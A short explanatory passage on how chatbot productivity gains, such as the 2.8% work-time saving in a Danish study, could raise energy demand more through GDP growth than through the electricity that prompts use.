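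Danish chatbot users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their work time. If everyone in an office of 100 people saved that much, the total would equal nearly three full-time jobs. The firm could eventually rent less space or take on more clients with the same staff. At home, the effect on energy use depends on how people spend their free time.

Higher economic output from AI could add far more to energy demand than the electricity used by prompts. The IEA estimates that each 1% increase in GDP from AI raises energy demand by about 0.7%. At that ratio, if chatbots raised the world's GDP by 0.1%, energy use would rise by about 0.5 EJ, or roughly 135 terawatt-hours, a year. That is more than 30 times the IEA's estimate of the electricity needed to replace every conventional web search with a simple AI query.

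Nobody has shown that chatbots have raised GDP by that much. The Danish study did not measure output, and writing a complaint about missed bins more quickly may add little to GDP. The clearest way chatbots could raise energy use is through economic growth, as businesses use the time they save to produce and sell more.
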